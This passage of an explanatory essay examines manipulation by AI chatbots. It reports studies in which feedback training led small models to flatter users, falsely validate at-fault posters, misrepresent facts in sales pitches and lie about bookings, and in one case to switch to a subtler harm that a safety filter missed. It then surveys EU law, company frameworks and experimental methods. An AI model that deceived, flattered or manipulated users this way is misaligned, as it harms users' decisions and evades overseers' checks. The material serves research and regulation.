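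Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, found that such targeting depends on the information available to the model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, with simulated users whose emotional reactions served as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of such users from none to half. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

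Before training, the model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users barely changed this figure, but it rose by 3 or 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of such users. The model still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who weren't, but it became more likely to side with either group. Asking for honesty did not measurably protect posters. In the runs where about a quarter or half of users sought validation, the figure rose by an average of 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and 13 points for those who made no request.

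When the researchers told the model during training what each user wanted, it did target people, much as Williams and colleagues had found. It sided with at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of at-fault posters with other goals.

Zhang and colleagues varied the share of validation-seekers, in effect comparing environments where siding with users earned more or less reward. The training process passes the functional test because it produced more endorsement only where endorsement was rewarded. The finished model doesn't clearly pass, because it also sided with people who had asked for honesty and presumably wouldn't have rewarded endorsement. The study doesn't settle whether the model's replies were manipulative. False reassurance might count as manipulation on a trickery account, but the researchers measured only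 what the model wrote, and no real person's belief was at stake.

They also tried a reward that seemed safer, in which another model rated the whole dialogue using instructions that did not mention agreement. Endorsement still rose when half the users wanted validation, though somewhat less. The rater could see the users' replies, so their wish for validation probably affected its ratings. A designer could therefore remove users' ratings from the reward and still train a model to please them.

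Training can make harmful behaviour more common even when that behaviour is not what earns the reward. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models on the sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Misrepresentation, disinformation and related behaviours became more common in nine of ten comparisons, usually from a low starting point. In social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8% for a Qwen model but fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5% for a Llama model. In one version of the sales experiment, the Qwen model's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, yet simulated customers preferred its pitches to the untrained model's only 50.08% of the time. This gives little reason to think the misrepresentation was winning customers.

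All the experiments in which models learned to deceive or to side with at-fault users relied on simulated users and small models. The evidence from real users concerns flattery, impulsive advice and cheerful farewells. It seems well established that training on people's reactions can produce behaviour that designers didn't want, but no one knows whether it has taught a widely used chatbot to single out vulnerable people. Ordinary safety tests might not reveal such behaviour. Williams and colleagues' models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and standard tests also missed the change in Zhang and colleagues' model.

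### Does anyone have to intend it?

Chatbot users disagree about this too. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users saw ChatGPT's flattery as a by-product of training, others as a business decision to keep people using it, and others as something users had brought on themselves.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation must be intentional, and Akbulut and colleagues similarly write of "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason. Requiring intention excludes accidents. It seems wrong to say that an honest risk warning manipulated an anxious saver just because it happened to panic him. But anyone who holds this view must decide what counts as an intention in a chatbot. If only minds have intentions and chatbots lack minds, nobody manipulated the hurried saver in the case where no employee knew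 about the sentence. If functional intent is enough, the chatbot may have manipulated him, but the verdict could change once the sentence becomes a habit, even though nothing changes for the people reading it.

A weaker requirement is carelessness. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator must have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it, but need not be aware of intending to manipulate. Some companies fit this description well, such as one that trains a chatbot to earn good ratings and never checks how it earns them. Carelessness is harder to define for the chatbot itself. If a chatbot never cares about anything, then everything it writes is careless, including an accurate list of fees. Changing the facts in the savings test is one way around this problem, because it tests whether the chatbot's sentences depend on what is true, not whether the chatbot cares.

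On a third view, only the effects matter. The hurried saver has the same complaint whether his fear came from a plan, an oversight or a coincidence. Kenton and colleagues come close to this view, although their definition also requires a benefit to the system. Carroll and colleagues report that financial market manipulation legally requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom, and EU law on AI refers to a practice's "objective" or its "effect". A regulator who looks only at effects can ignore how a company trained its chatbot, but must still distinguish a saver whom the chatbot misled from one who panicked at a fair warning.

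Others focus on the people who build or run the system. Carroll and colleagues insist that talk of a system's intent does not excuse its designers, and OpenAI accepted responsibility for interpreting user feedback correctly. Designers' claim that they didn't foresee the result has become a weaker excuse since 2024. *Position* (2026) calls sycophancy a "predictable failure mode" of training that rewards affirmation, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how flaws in human feedback can produce it. A business that instructs the chatbot to push one fund may share the blame.

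This view is compatible with any of the others, because it concerns who should be held responsible for the harm and leaves open whether the harm was manipulation. Someone could consistently hold that the savings chatbot manipulated nobody, because it had no intentions, and that the company still owes the hurried saver compensation.

Functional intent seems more useful for predicting what a system will do next than for deciding whether it wronged someone. Blocking the regret sentence may solve the problem if it was a fluke or a phrase copied from a sales email. But if training selected it because it made people invest, further training may produce another sentence that has the same effect. Williams and colleagues saw this with their booking assistant. When they used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant no longer learned to lie about successful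 bookings but instead learned to talk users out of their trips, which was harder to detect.

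## What do the law and AI developers count as manipulation?

The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI systems since 2 February 2025, and several AI developers have written their own definitions. Someone checking the savings chatbot against the ban and these definitions would have to look for different things each time. Most combine several criteria, which can include the technique used in a reply, the aim behind it, its effect on users, the harm that follows and the number of people affected.

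### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
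4. This causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, are the fullest official interpretation of these conditions. The guidelines are not binding. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

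The Act does not define any of the three kinds of technique. The European Commission describes subliminal techniques as ones that influence people without their awareness. Its examples include briefly flashed images and misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another. The second version of the savings sentence does something similar. But "subliminal" is an odd word for a sentence the user has read, and "purposefully manipulative" seems to fit better. The Commission uses that term for techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. People may notice such a technique and still be unable to resist it, so a technique does not have to be covert to fall under this part of the ban.

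Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The European Commission says a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people give them good feedback. This could cover the savings chatbot that learned to frighten customers without any employee knowing. The Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the company took suitable precautions. It offers no test for telling learned from incidental behaviour, though training copies of the chatbot in two environments, as described earlier, might help.

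Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The company used a deceptive technique if it invented the claim about savers' regrets. But if the chatbot made the claim up by mistake, the European Commission thinks the ban may not apply, especially if the company warned users about such errors, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health, education and elections.

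### An objective or an effect

An investigator can meet the third condition by showing that distorting behaviour was an objective of the company or of the system itself. Design documents and the system prompt would be good evidence of this. The investigator can also meet it by showing that the technique has this effect, whatever anyone intended. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that is meant to encourage healthy habits but pushes some users into excessive exercise without rest or water.

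The European Commission does not require the effect to have happened yet. It accepts evidence that a system is capable of impairing people's decisions, as long as there is a plausible causal link between the technique and the behaviour. This approach comes from EU consumer law, under which a practice can be unfair if it is likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy. However, the provision's wording refers to "causing" people to decide differently, so the Commission's reading is generous and a court might require more evidence.

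Authorities should normally consider an "average" individual in the group that the system affects, but when a chatbot tailors its messages to each user, the European Commission also allows them to examine its effect on particular people. The outcome for the savings chatbot could depend on whom they consider, because the average customer might look up the figures, as the careful user did, while the hurried user invests the same evening.

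### Harm and vulnerability

The harm has to be significant. *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on financial interests. The European Commission's list of factors to weigh includes how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Losing most of a pension would probably qualify, but losing €50 presumably would not. The Commission gives no figure for the threshold and leaves it to be decided case by case. Harm doesn't count if it results from outside events that the company could not reasonably foresee or control.

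Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. An investigator has to show that the system exploited the vulnerability, but not that it used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique or impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that their vulnerability already reduces that ability.

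This provision might cover the hurried user if they were deeply in debt, but being ten years from retirement would not be enough. Loneliness does not count because anyone can be lonely, but a system that exploits it may still breach Article 5(1)(a). One of the European Commission's examples is a system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity to target them with deceptive investment schemes.

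### Persuasion that remains lawful

According to the European Commission, lawful persuasion is accurate, is open about its objectives, and supports people's ability to weigh information and choose for themselves. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Using AI to personalise advertising does not in itself make it manipulative, and even subliminal techniques can be acceptable if someone has freely agreed to them, for instance to learn a language faster.

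The Commission also says that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This distinction is a poor guide to sales. If the company tells savers the true and relevant survey result but doesn't mention the commission it earns, it hasn't been open about its objectives, so it doesn't fit the description of persuasion. The conversation is illegal only if the other conditions also hold.

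The harm condition also leaves some clear manipulation outside the ban. In another of the European Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The users suffer some temporary discomfort, but the benefit to their health outweighs it, so Article 5 doesn't apply. Other laws might still apply. EU consumer law, for example, has no threshold of significant harm, and the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead consumers if it is presented in a distorting way.

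### Who enforces the ban

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5, and the Act required each member state to designate its authorities by 2 August 2025. They can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the European Commission wants the prohibitions read narrowly, which will make borderline cases like the savings sentence harder to bring.

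The Act does not cover research and development before a system reaches the market. A laboratory may therefore build a chatbot that uses manipulative techniques and study how people respond, subject to the usual ethical and legal rules for research. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company couldn't avoid the ban by calling its live sales chatbot an experiment.

### Manipulation as a systemic risk

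The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, concerns the models underlying the AI systems that Article 5 covers. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), its safety chapter is relevant only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale damage.

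CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these providers must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and cyber offence. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that providers must write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world. They then estimate each risk's likelihood and severity, decide whether it is acceptable and, if it isn't, reduce it and assess it again.

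The Code's appendix describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A bank's chatbot that frightens a few hundred savers is therefore unlikely to be a systemic risk on its own. But a provider might have to consider whether its model would let thousands of businesses run such chatbots, each adapting its pitch to the customer. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

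### Google DeepMind's two kinds of harm

Google DeepMind's researchers distinguish process harm, which lies in how a person is influenced, from outcome harm, which results from that influence. El-Sayed and colleagues attribute process harm to the manipulative elements of persuasion, which typically damage a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking.

According to Akbulut and colleagues, rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm. For example, an AI system might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. They say manipulation always involves process harm, and that it also causes outcome harm if it succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person.

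El-Sayed and colleagues give several reasons for focusing on process harm. Outcomes depend heavily on context. For example, advice to track calories may help one person but endanger another who is already underweight. Outcomes also have many causes, so a developer can more easily change how a model argues than trace its effects on users. The researchers also think people agree more about whether manipulation is harmful than about whether some outcomes are. Even if that is true, people who agree that manipulation is harmful can still disagree about which replies are manipulative.

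Their definition covers outputs likely to "shape, reinforce, or change" what people believe, prefer or do. The word "reinforce" matters for testing because a chatbot that uses fear to keep a nervous saver nervous may be manipulating her even though her rating of the fund stays the same.

Akbulut and colleagues use a model's propensity as a proxy for process harm and its efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm. They contrast this approach with the AI Act and the Code of Practice, which they say define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. That description is only partly right for Article 5(1)(a) of the Act, which also sets a condition on the technique used, so a system that seriously harmed people through honest argument would not breach it.

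### Thresholds and rules of conduct

Google DeepMind also has a company-wide Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. The September 2025 version added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A manipulative reply is not enough to meet this threshold, and neither is a large average change in belief if little harm would follow.

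OpenAI had moved in the other direction five months earlier, in April 2025, when it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which governs how the company tests for dangerous capabilities. The framework had tracked persuasion since 2023, and release decisions under it no longer depend on a persuasion score. OpenAI said that the framework deals with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and that persuasion didn't meet its criteria. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

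OpenAI's rules for model behaviour are in its Model Spec. The 2025 versions prohibited models from steering users to serve the model's own agenda, and counted psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of steering. A tester who knew the relevant facts could look for selective emphasis in a transcript.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also sets a standard of conduct. It tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It describes a warning sign: Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or would expect the person to be upset on finding out. This resembles Strawson's idea that some intentions work in the open. The test is easier to apply to a planned sales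 tactic than to a habit acquired in training, which the model may not be able to report.

### One conversation, several verdicts

Suppose the company uses the true sentence that it chose in order to frighten people. The hurried user has €40,000 in savings and moves €2,000 into the fund that evening. A year later, he or she has made €80. Other customers invest similarly small amounts. The table shows how the main rules would apply.

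| Rule or definition | What a tester has to observe | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Technique, objective or effect, and actual or likely significant harm | Not prohibited, because significant harm is unlikely |
| EU consumer law | Likely effect on an average consumer's decision | Possibly unfair, even though the sentence is true |
| Process harm | Technique and its likely effect on reasoning | Present |
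| Outcome harm | What the saver did and how it affected him | None so far |
| Code of Practice | What the model could do to large populations or key decision-makers | One conversation cannot show this |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Capability, high-stakes setting and severe scale | One conversation cannot show this |
| Anthropic's constitution | Technique, and whether the model could be open about it | Violated, if a Claude model wrote the reply |

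Suppose instead that the chatbot gives the careful user accurate information about returns, fees and risks, and she invests most of her savings just before the market collapses. Her loss is a serious outcome harm, but the chatbot has done no process harm, and Article 5(1)(a) would not apply because the chatbot used no prohibited technique. A company could therefore truthfully report that its chatbot complies with one definition while a critic truthfully reports that it fails another.

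### Why likely effects depend on people and settings

A tester can identify a false statement by comparing it with the facts, but to establish a likely effect she needs to know how often it happens among certain people in certain circumstances.

Suppose 10,000 of the company's customers see the frightening sentence and 10,000 similar customers see the fund's past returns and fees instead. In this invented example, 1,200 people in the first group invest, compared with 900 in the second. The difference suggests that about 300 more people in the first group invested than would have if they had seen the returns and fees. A tester can't tell from these totals which people those were. If the sentence also put some customers off, as it did the wary user, it must have led more than 300 others to invest. Without the second group, a tester might blame the sentence for all 1,200 decisions.

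The same sentence might make almost no difference to experienced investors. It might make a larger difference to customers who had just lost their jobs, and more of them might soon need the money back. In a training game with pretend money, it could change just as many decisions without anyone losing real money.

The law doesn't always require an experiment. The European Commission notes that the average-consumer test is not statistical, so authorities don't have to prove that a certain percentage of people were misled. They can use their own judgment of how people typically react, though the Commission advises them to draw on behavioural research and other data. Their judgment can still be wrong if they consider the wrong population. For example, if the chatbot mentions regret only to users who say they are close to retirement, the authority needs to consider how those users typically react,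 not how all customers do.

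## How is a change of belief measured?

Researchers can estimate the effect of a frightening sentence by comparing the purchases of customers who read it with those of similar customers who read a fund's past returns instead, though nobody can tell which customers the sentence influenced. Most experiments on persuasion by chatbots compare groups in the same way, but measure people's ratings of a statement instead of their purchases.

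### The steps of an experiment

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories. Their second experiment, with 903 American adults, went like this:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing. A language model restated it as a single statement, and they rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
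2. The researchers assigned each participant to a group at random.
3. One group discussed the theory with a chatbot that argued against it, and another read a single message arguing against it. The control group chatted with an AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or American medical care.
4. Everyone rated the statement again.

Ratings fell by 14.6 points in the conversation group and by 1.4 points in the control group, a difference of about 13 points.

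A rating taken right after a conversation can't show whether a change of belief will last, so some researchers add a follow-up. In one earlier experiment, researchers contacted participants again about 12 days later, and about 78% of each group responded.

### Why the assignment has to be random

Suppose a saver would rate the risky fund at 55 after talking to a chatbot and at 42 after a control conversation. The chatbot's effect on her is the difference, 13 points. But she can have only one of the two conversations, so nobody can observe both ratings. If Y(1) is a person's final rating with the chatbot and Y(0) is the same person's final rating without it, the average treatment effect is:

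**Average treatment effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]**

E is the average over everyone in the experiment. The right-hand side is useful because its two averages can come from two different groups of people.

A control group is needed because no theory accurately predicts each person's Y(0). Random assignment works without such predictions because chance puts careful, hurried and wary savers into both groups in similar proportions. It also balances unrecorded differences. If savers chose their own group, the ones who talked to the chatbot might be those already keen to invest.

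Random assignment never balances the groups perfectly. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that the difference between the groups reflects the effect plus some random noise. If individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 22 points, as in the PUPPET conversations, the difference between two groups of 100 people will typically be off by about 3 points (22 × √(2/100)). With 1,000 people in each group, it will typically be off by about 1 point.

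Subtracting each person's first rating from their final one can reduce this noise by removing existing differences between people. Suppose first and final ratings each have a standard deviation of 25 points and correlate at 0.8. The changes then have a standard deviation of about 16 points (25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8))). A researcher who had only final ratings would need about two and a half times as many people for the same precision. If the correlation were below 0.5, though, subtracting first ratings would add noise.

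### Two chatbots ranked in opposite orders

Effects also depend on how researchers summarize the ratings. In this invented example, each group has 100 people, all of whom start at 45.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that rise | 90 people, by 6 points | 20 people, by 40 points | 10 people, by 6 points |
| Mean rise | 5.4 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Mean rise minus control | 4.8 | 7.4 | – |
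| Share who cross 50 | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| Odds of crossing 50 | 90 to 10 | 20 to 80 | 10 to 90 |
| Odds ratio against control | 81 | 2.25 | – |

Chatbot B has the larger average effect, but chatbot A moves far more people across the midpoint. A's users crossed it by rising only from 45 to 51, and the 20 B users who crossed it count the same even though they finished at 85.

Odds are the number of people who crossed divided by the number who didn't. The odds are 9 for chatbot A and one ninth for the control group, so the odds ratio is 9 divided by one ninth, or 81. But only nine times as many people crossed with chatbot A as in the control group. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind report their results as odds ratios, so readers need the underlying percentages to see how many people each ratio represents.

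To compare studies that used different scales, researchers often divide the effect by a standard deviation. The result is called Cohen's d, or Hedges' g after a correction for small samples. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) used Hedges' g to combine studies with five-point scales, a 101-point scale and a yes-or-no outcome.

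The choice of standard deviation can change the ranking too. If we divide each chatbot's effect by the pooled standard deviation of its own group and the control group, chatbot A scores about 2.7 and B scores 0.65. B scores lower because it changed some people's beliefs a lot and others' not at all, which increased the standard deviation in its group. If we divide by the control group's standard deviation alone, A still scores 2.7, but B scores 4.1.

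The choice of standard deviation also changes the effect size in real data. Everyone in Costello and colleagues' first experiment had to start with a belief rating of 50 or above, so ratings varied less before the standard conversation (a standard deviation of 15.6 points) than after it (24.6). Dividing the average fall of 10.9 points by the first standard deviation gives an effect size of 0.70, while dividing by the second gives 0.44. The paper reports 0.54, based on the average of the two standard deviations.

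### What the average leaves out

Chatbot B's mean rise would also be 8 points if each of its 100 users had risen by 8. A company worried about customers moving their pensions into a risky fund would be much more concerned about 20 people who end up at 85 than about 100 people who end up at 53. Reporting every person's change, or at least the share who moved by more than 20 or 30 points, would distinguish the two cases.

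The average change in belief can also be large when few people cross the midpoint of the scale. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 23% of those who began above 50 and talked to the debunking chatbot ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Most of the others still leaned toward their theory because their initial ratings were so high.

Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in an average, as they partly did for the three savers in the first section. Ignoring the direction of each change prevents this, but random changes in ratings then add up too. This measure therefore needs a control group as much as the average does.

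Researchers can check whether an average hides differences between participants by grouping them according to something recorded before the conversation. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) did this in an exploratory analysis in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, and found that conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but increased political actions mainly among people who already supported it.

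Each subgroup result is still an average. In the invented example, nobody in the control group rose by 40 points, so chatbot B probably caused the 20 large changes in its group. In a real experiment, some people in the control group usually change a lot too, and an experimenter can't tell which of the large changes in the chatbot group would have happened anyway.

### Participants who guess the desired answer

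A participant who realises that the researchers expect the chatbot to persuade her might raise her rating to be helpful. Psychologists call this an experimenter demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, looked for it by repeating five political science designs with more than 12,000 respondents. They told some respondents, chosen at random, what the researchers expected to find, then calculated:

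**(effect among people told the hypothesis) − (effect among people told nothing)**

If people try to confirm what researchers expect, this difference should be positive, but it was generally indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers also offered a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis, the effect grew by 14 percentage points in one experiment on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and by about 5 in another. Among people recruited through a survey company, even the bonus made no detectable difference. Mummolo and Peterson calculated that, at worst, eager respondents in an ordinary survey might inflate an effect of 18 percentage points to 21.

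Their result may be too reassuring for chatbot experiments. Many respondents could not identify the hypothesis even after reading it, so they may not have been paying enough attention to help confirm it. Someone who has typed several messages to a chatbot is probably more attentive and would almost certainly notice which side the chatbot is on.

Economists have found modest effects with stronger prompts. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth deliberately induced demand in 11 classic tasks and estimated bounds on its influence averaging 0.13 standard deviations, or about 3 points on a slider with a standard deviation of 25. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* reports that deliberately pushing the two groups in opposite directions did not remove or reverse real effects, but in larger online samples it produced apparent effects where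 there should have been none. A 13-point effect could therefore easily be real even if participants were somewhat eager to please, but a 2-point difference between two chatbots might not be.

A 2026 review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects. One common precaution is to hide the question that matters among others. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations about feminism, participants also answered a distractor question about climate change.

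Two experiments told participants that a chatbot would try to persuade them. Costello and colleagues found that this made no detectable difference to persuasion, although their test would probably have missed a difference of less than about 6 points. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion among 1,500 participants. Neither study found the increase we would expect if participants were eager to please the researchers. But a warning also gives people a reason to resist the chatbot, and that resistance could hide a smaller desire to please.

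### Ratings that change by themselves

People asked the same question twice often give different answers. This random variation doesn't bias the comparison between the two groups, but it makes effects harder to detect, and it can move someone's answer from 49 to 51 even if they haven't changed their mind.

Random variation in ratings becomes a bias when researchers choose participants by their first rating. Some people who rate a theory at 80 would have said 70 on another day, and they tend to drift back when asked again, an effect called regression to the mean. The drift was small in Costello and colleagues' second experiment, where the control group's members had all started at 50 or above and their ratings fell by only 1.4 points. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a study in which participants chose from topics on which their own belief and confidence had been lowest. Their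 ratings would probably have risen a little without any persuasion. Both conditions used the same selection rule and the same manipulative chatbot, so comparing them is still fair, but the rise within either one is harder to interpret.

The context of a question can matter more than this drift. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) gave Americans identical figures showing small falls in unemployment and inflation, and asked whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. With these answers scored 100, 50 and 0, mentioning the opposing party lowered ratings by 5 to 10 points. If a chatbot mentions a political party, some of the measured change may likewise come from how people describe the facts rather than what they think the facts are.

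Asking for a first rating could also affect the second, because people may stick to their earlier answer to seem consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston largely dismissed this worry in a 2021 paper. *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly practised survey-takers. Even so, of the 198 works that had cited the 2021 paper by January 2025, 88 cited it solely to justify using the same design. A researcher could test for the problem by skipping the first rating for a random half of participants.

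### People who drop out

People who drop out after random assignment can make the groups differ, while those who drop out before it only limit who the results apply to. Suppose a chatbot would raise the belief ratings of 80 savers by 10 points and lower those of 20 warier savers by 10 points, for an average rise of 6. If the 20 warier savers lose patience and quit, the remaining 80 show an average rise of 10.

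In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 5.1% of people dropped out of the conversation group, 2.4% out of the control group and 0.8% out of the group that read a single message. When the researchers included the dropouts and assumed that their beliefs had not changed, the conversation still lowered belief ratings by about 12.5 points more than the control condition did. Even if all 18 people who left the conversation group had become 20 points more confident in their theory, the average fall in that group would have been 12.8 points instead of 14.6.

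Larger losses of participants would be harder to dismiss. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) lost 178 people through connection errors, unfinished questionnaires and conversations shorter than the required six interactions. The connection errors may be harmless, but a minimum length can exclude people who stopped because what the chatbot wrote put them off.

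### What the control group does

The size of the measured effect depends on what researchers compare the chatbot with. If the control group does nothing, researchers can't tell whether the effect came from the chatbot's arguments or from spending ten minutes thinking about the topic. Giving the control group an unrelated activity accounts for the passage of time and for drifting ratings. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) used texts about subjects such as coral reefs and lighthouses for this purpose.

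A control group that does an unrelated activity can't show whether the conversation was necessary, so researchers need a third group that receives similar arguments in another form, like the people who read a single message in Costello and colleagues' experiment. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) included both a placebo and human persuasion in the form of a 30-to-60-second campaign video. Comparing the chatbot with the video can show whether the chatbot adds to existing methods, but the result depends partly on the video's quality.

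Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group arguments that favoured one side. In the finance experiment, participants in this group turned over three cards praising the fund the researchers wanted to promote and three criticising the other. The odds ratios therefore compare a chatbot with one-sided reading, and a chatbot with a ratio of 1 could still have had an effect, but no larger than that of the cards. In the invented example, cards that raised ratings by 5 points would cut chatbot A's effect from 4.8 points to 0.4, even if the chatbot stayed the same. The researchers found that their health cards, presented as focus-group reviews, were unusually effective, which they suggest could partly explain why the chatbot appeared weaker on health.

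### Opinions formed during the survey

Someone who has never thought about a question can still answer it on a slider. If her answer later rises from 45 to 51, she may have formed a first opinion rather than changed an existing one.

One remedy is to let people decline to answer. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022) describes an experiment on electricity technologies in which participants could answer "cannot choose" instead of picking a point on a nine-point scale. Another is to look for signs of a settled view in people's own words. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), a language model searched participants' comments for explicit statements that the task had confirmed something they already believed. This method misses people who had a firm view but didn't mention it.

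It is unclear how much newly formed opinions inflate measured effects, but such opinions are common in some designs. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds and food supplements in their experiments, so no participant could have had an opinion about them beforehand. This setup may still be realistic, because people often ask chatbots about things they know little about. But the results show how easily a chatbot can shape a new opinion, and may be weak evidence about long-held ones.

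### From ratings to actions

The easiest question to ask people is how persuasive a message seemed. Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings may overstate persuasion, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and movement toward the chatbot's position as separate outcomes. Of the 12 results in the meta-analysis, only one concerned behaviour and one concerned intentions. The other ten were classed as attitudes, including two ratings of how effective a message seemed.

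A separate question about confidence can detect changes that an agreement scale misses. *The AI's Poker Face* asked participants for their belief and then how certain they were of it. If a saver's rating of the fund stays at 60 but the saver goes from certain to doubtful, only the second question shows the change. But confidence is also a rating, so it too can vary at random, and a participant eager to please can adjust it.

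Paying for correct answers gives people a reason to report what they believe. Mummolo and Peterson cite a study by Bullock and others in which small payments halved the gap between American partisans' answers to factual questions about politics. Some of the gap may therefore have reflected party loyalty rather than sincere belief. This method only works for questions whose answers researchers can check. For example, they could pay savers for correctly stating a fund's past return, but not for correctly judging whether the fund suits them.

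Stated intentions are closer to behaviour, but agreeing to do something takes little effort. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants in the finance experiment whether they would like to discuss their new strategy with a professional adviser. Someone can say yes out of politeness or curiosity and never contact one.

People have less reason to answer insincerely when their choice can cost them money. The same participants could keep a bonus of about a dollar or stake some of it on their chosen strategy. In the policy experiment, they could give up part or all of a $3 bonus to support a campaign group. The group was fictitious, as the researchers later told them, so the choice seemed costly only to participants who believed the group was real. These choices also depend on more than belief, since a participant who trusts the strategy may keep the dollar because they need it, and one who doubts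 it may stake the dollar for fun.

Hackenburg and colleagues recorded real actions. British participants could sign a real petition by opening a separate website, entering their name and email address, and agreeing to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. Some participants also gave real money to the organisation or clicked a screen up to 100 times to raise more for it.

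A petition signature shows that someone acted, but not that her beliefs changed, since she may have supported the cause for years and only needed a reminder. It is also a yes-or-no outcome, so it misses changes in belief too small to change whether she signs. And signing a petition during a paid survey is a much smaller commitment than moving a pension.

Even so, ratings may be a poor substitute for actions. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between effects on support for a petition and effects on signing it. Across eight persuasion strategies in a second study, the correlation was 0.18. With so few points to compare, either result is compatible with a true correlation of 0.5, so the two kinds of effect could still be moderately related. But a researcher can't assume that the chatbot with the largest effect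 on savers' ratings will also lead them to move the most money.

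## How far do conversations with AI move beliefs and actions?

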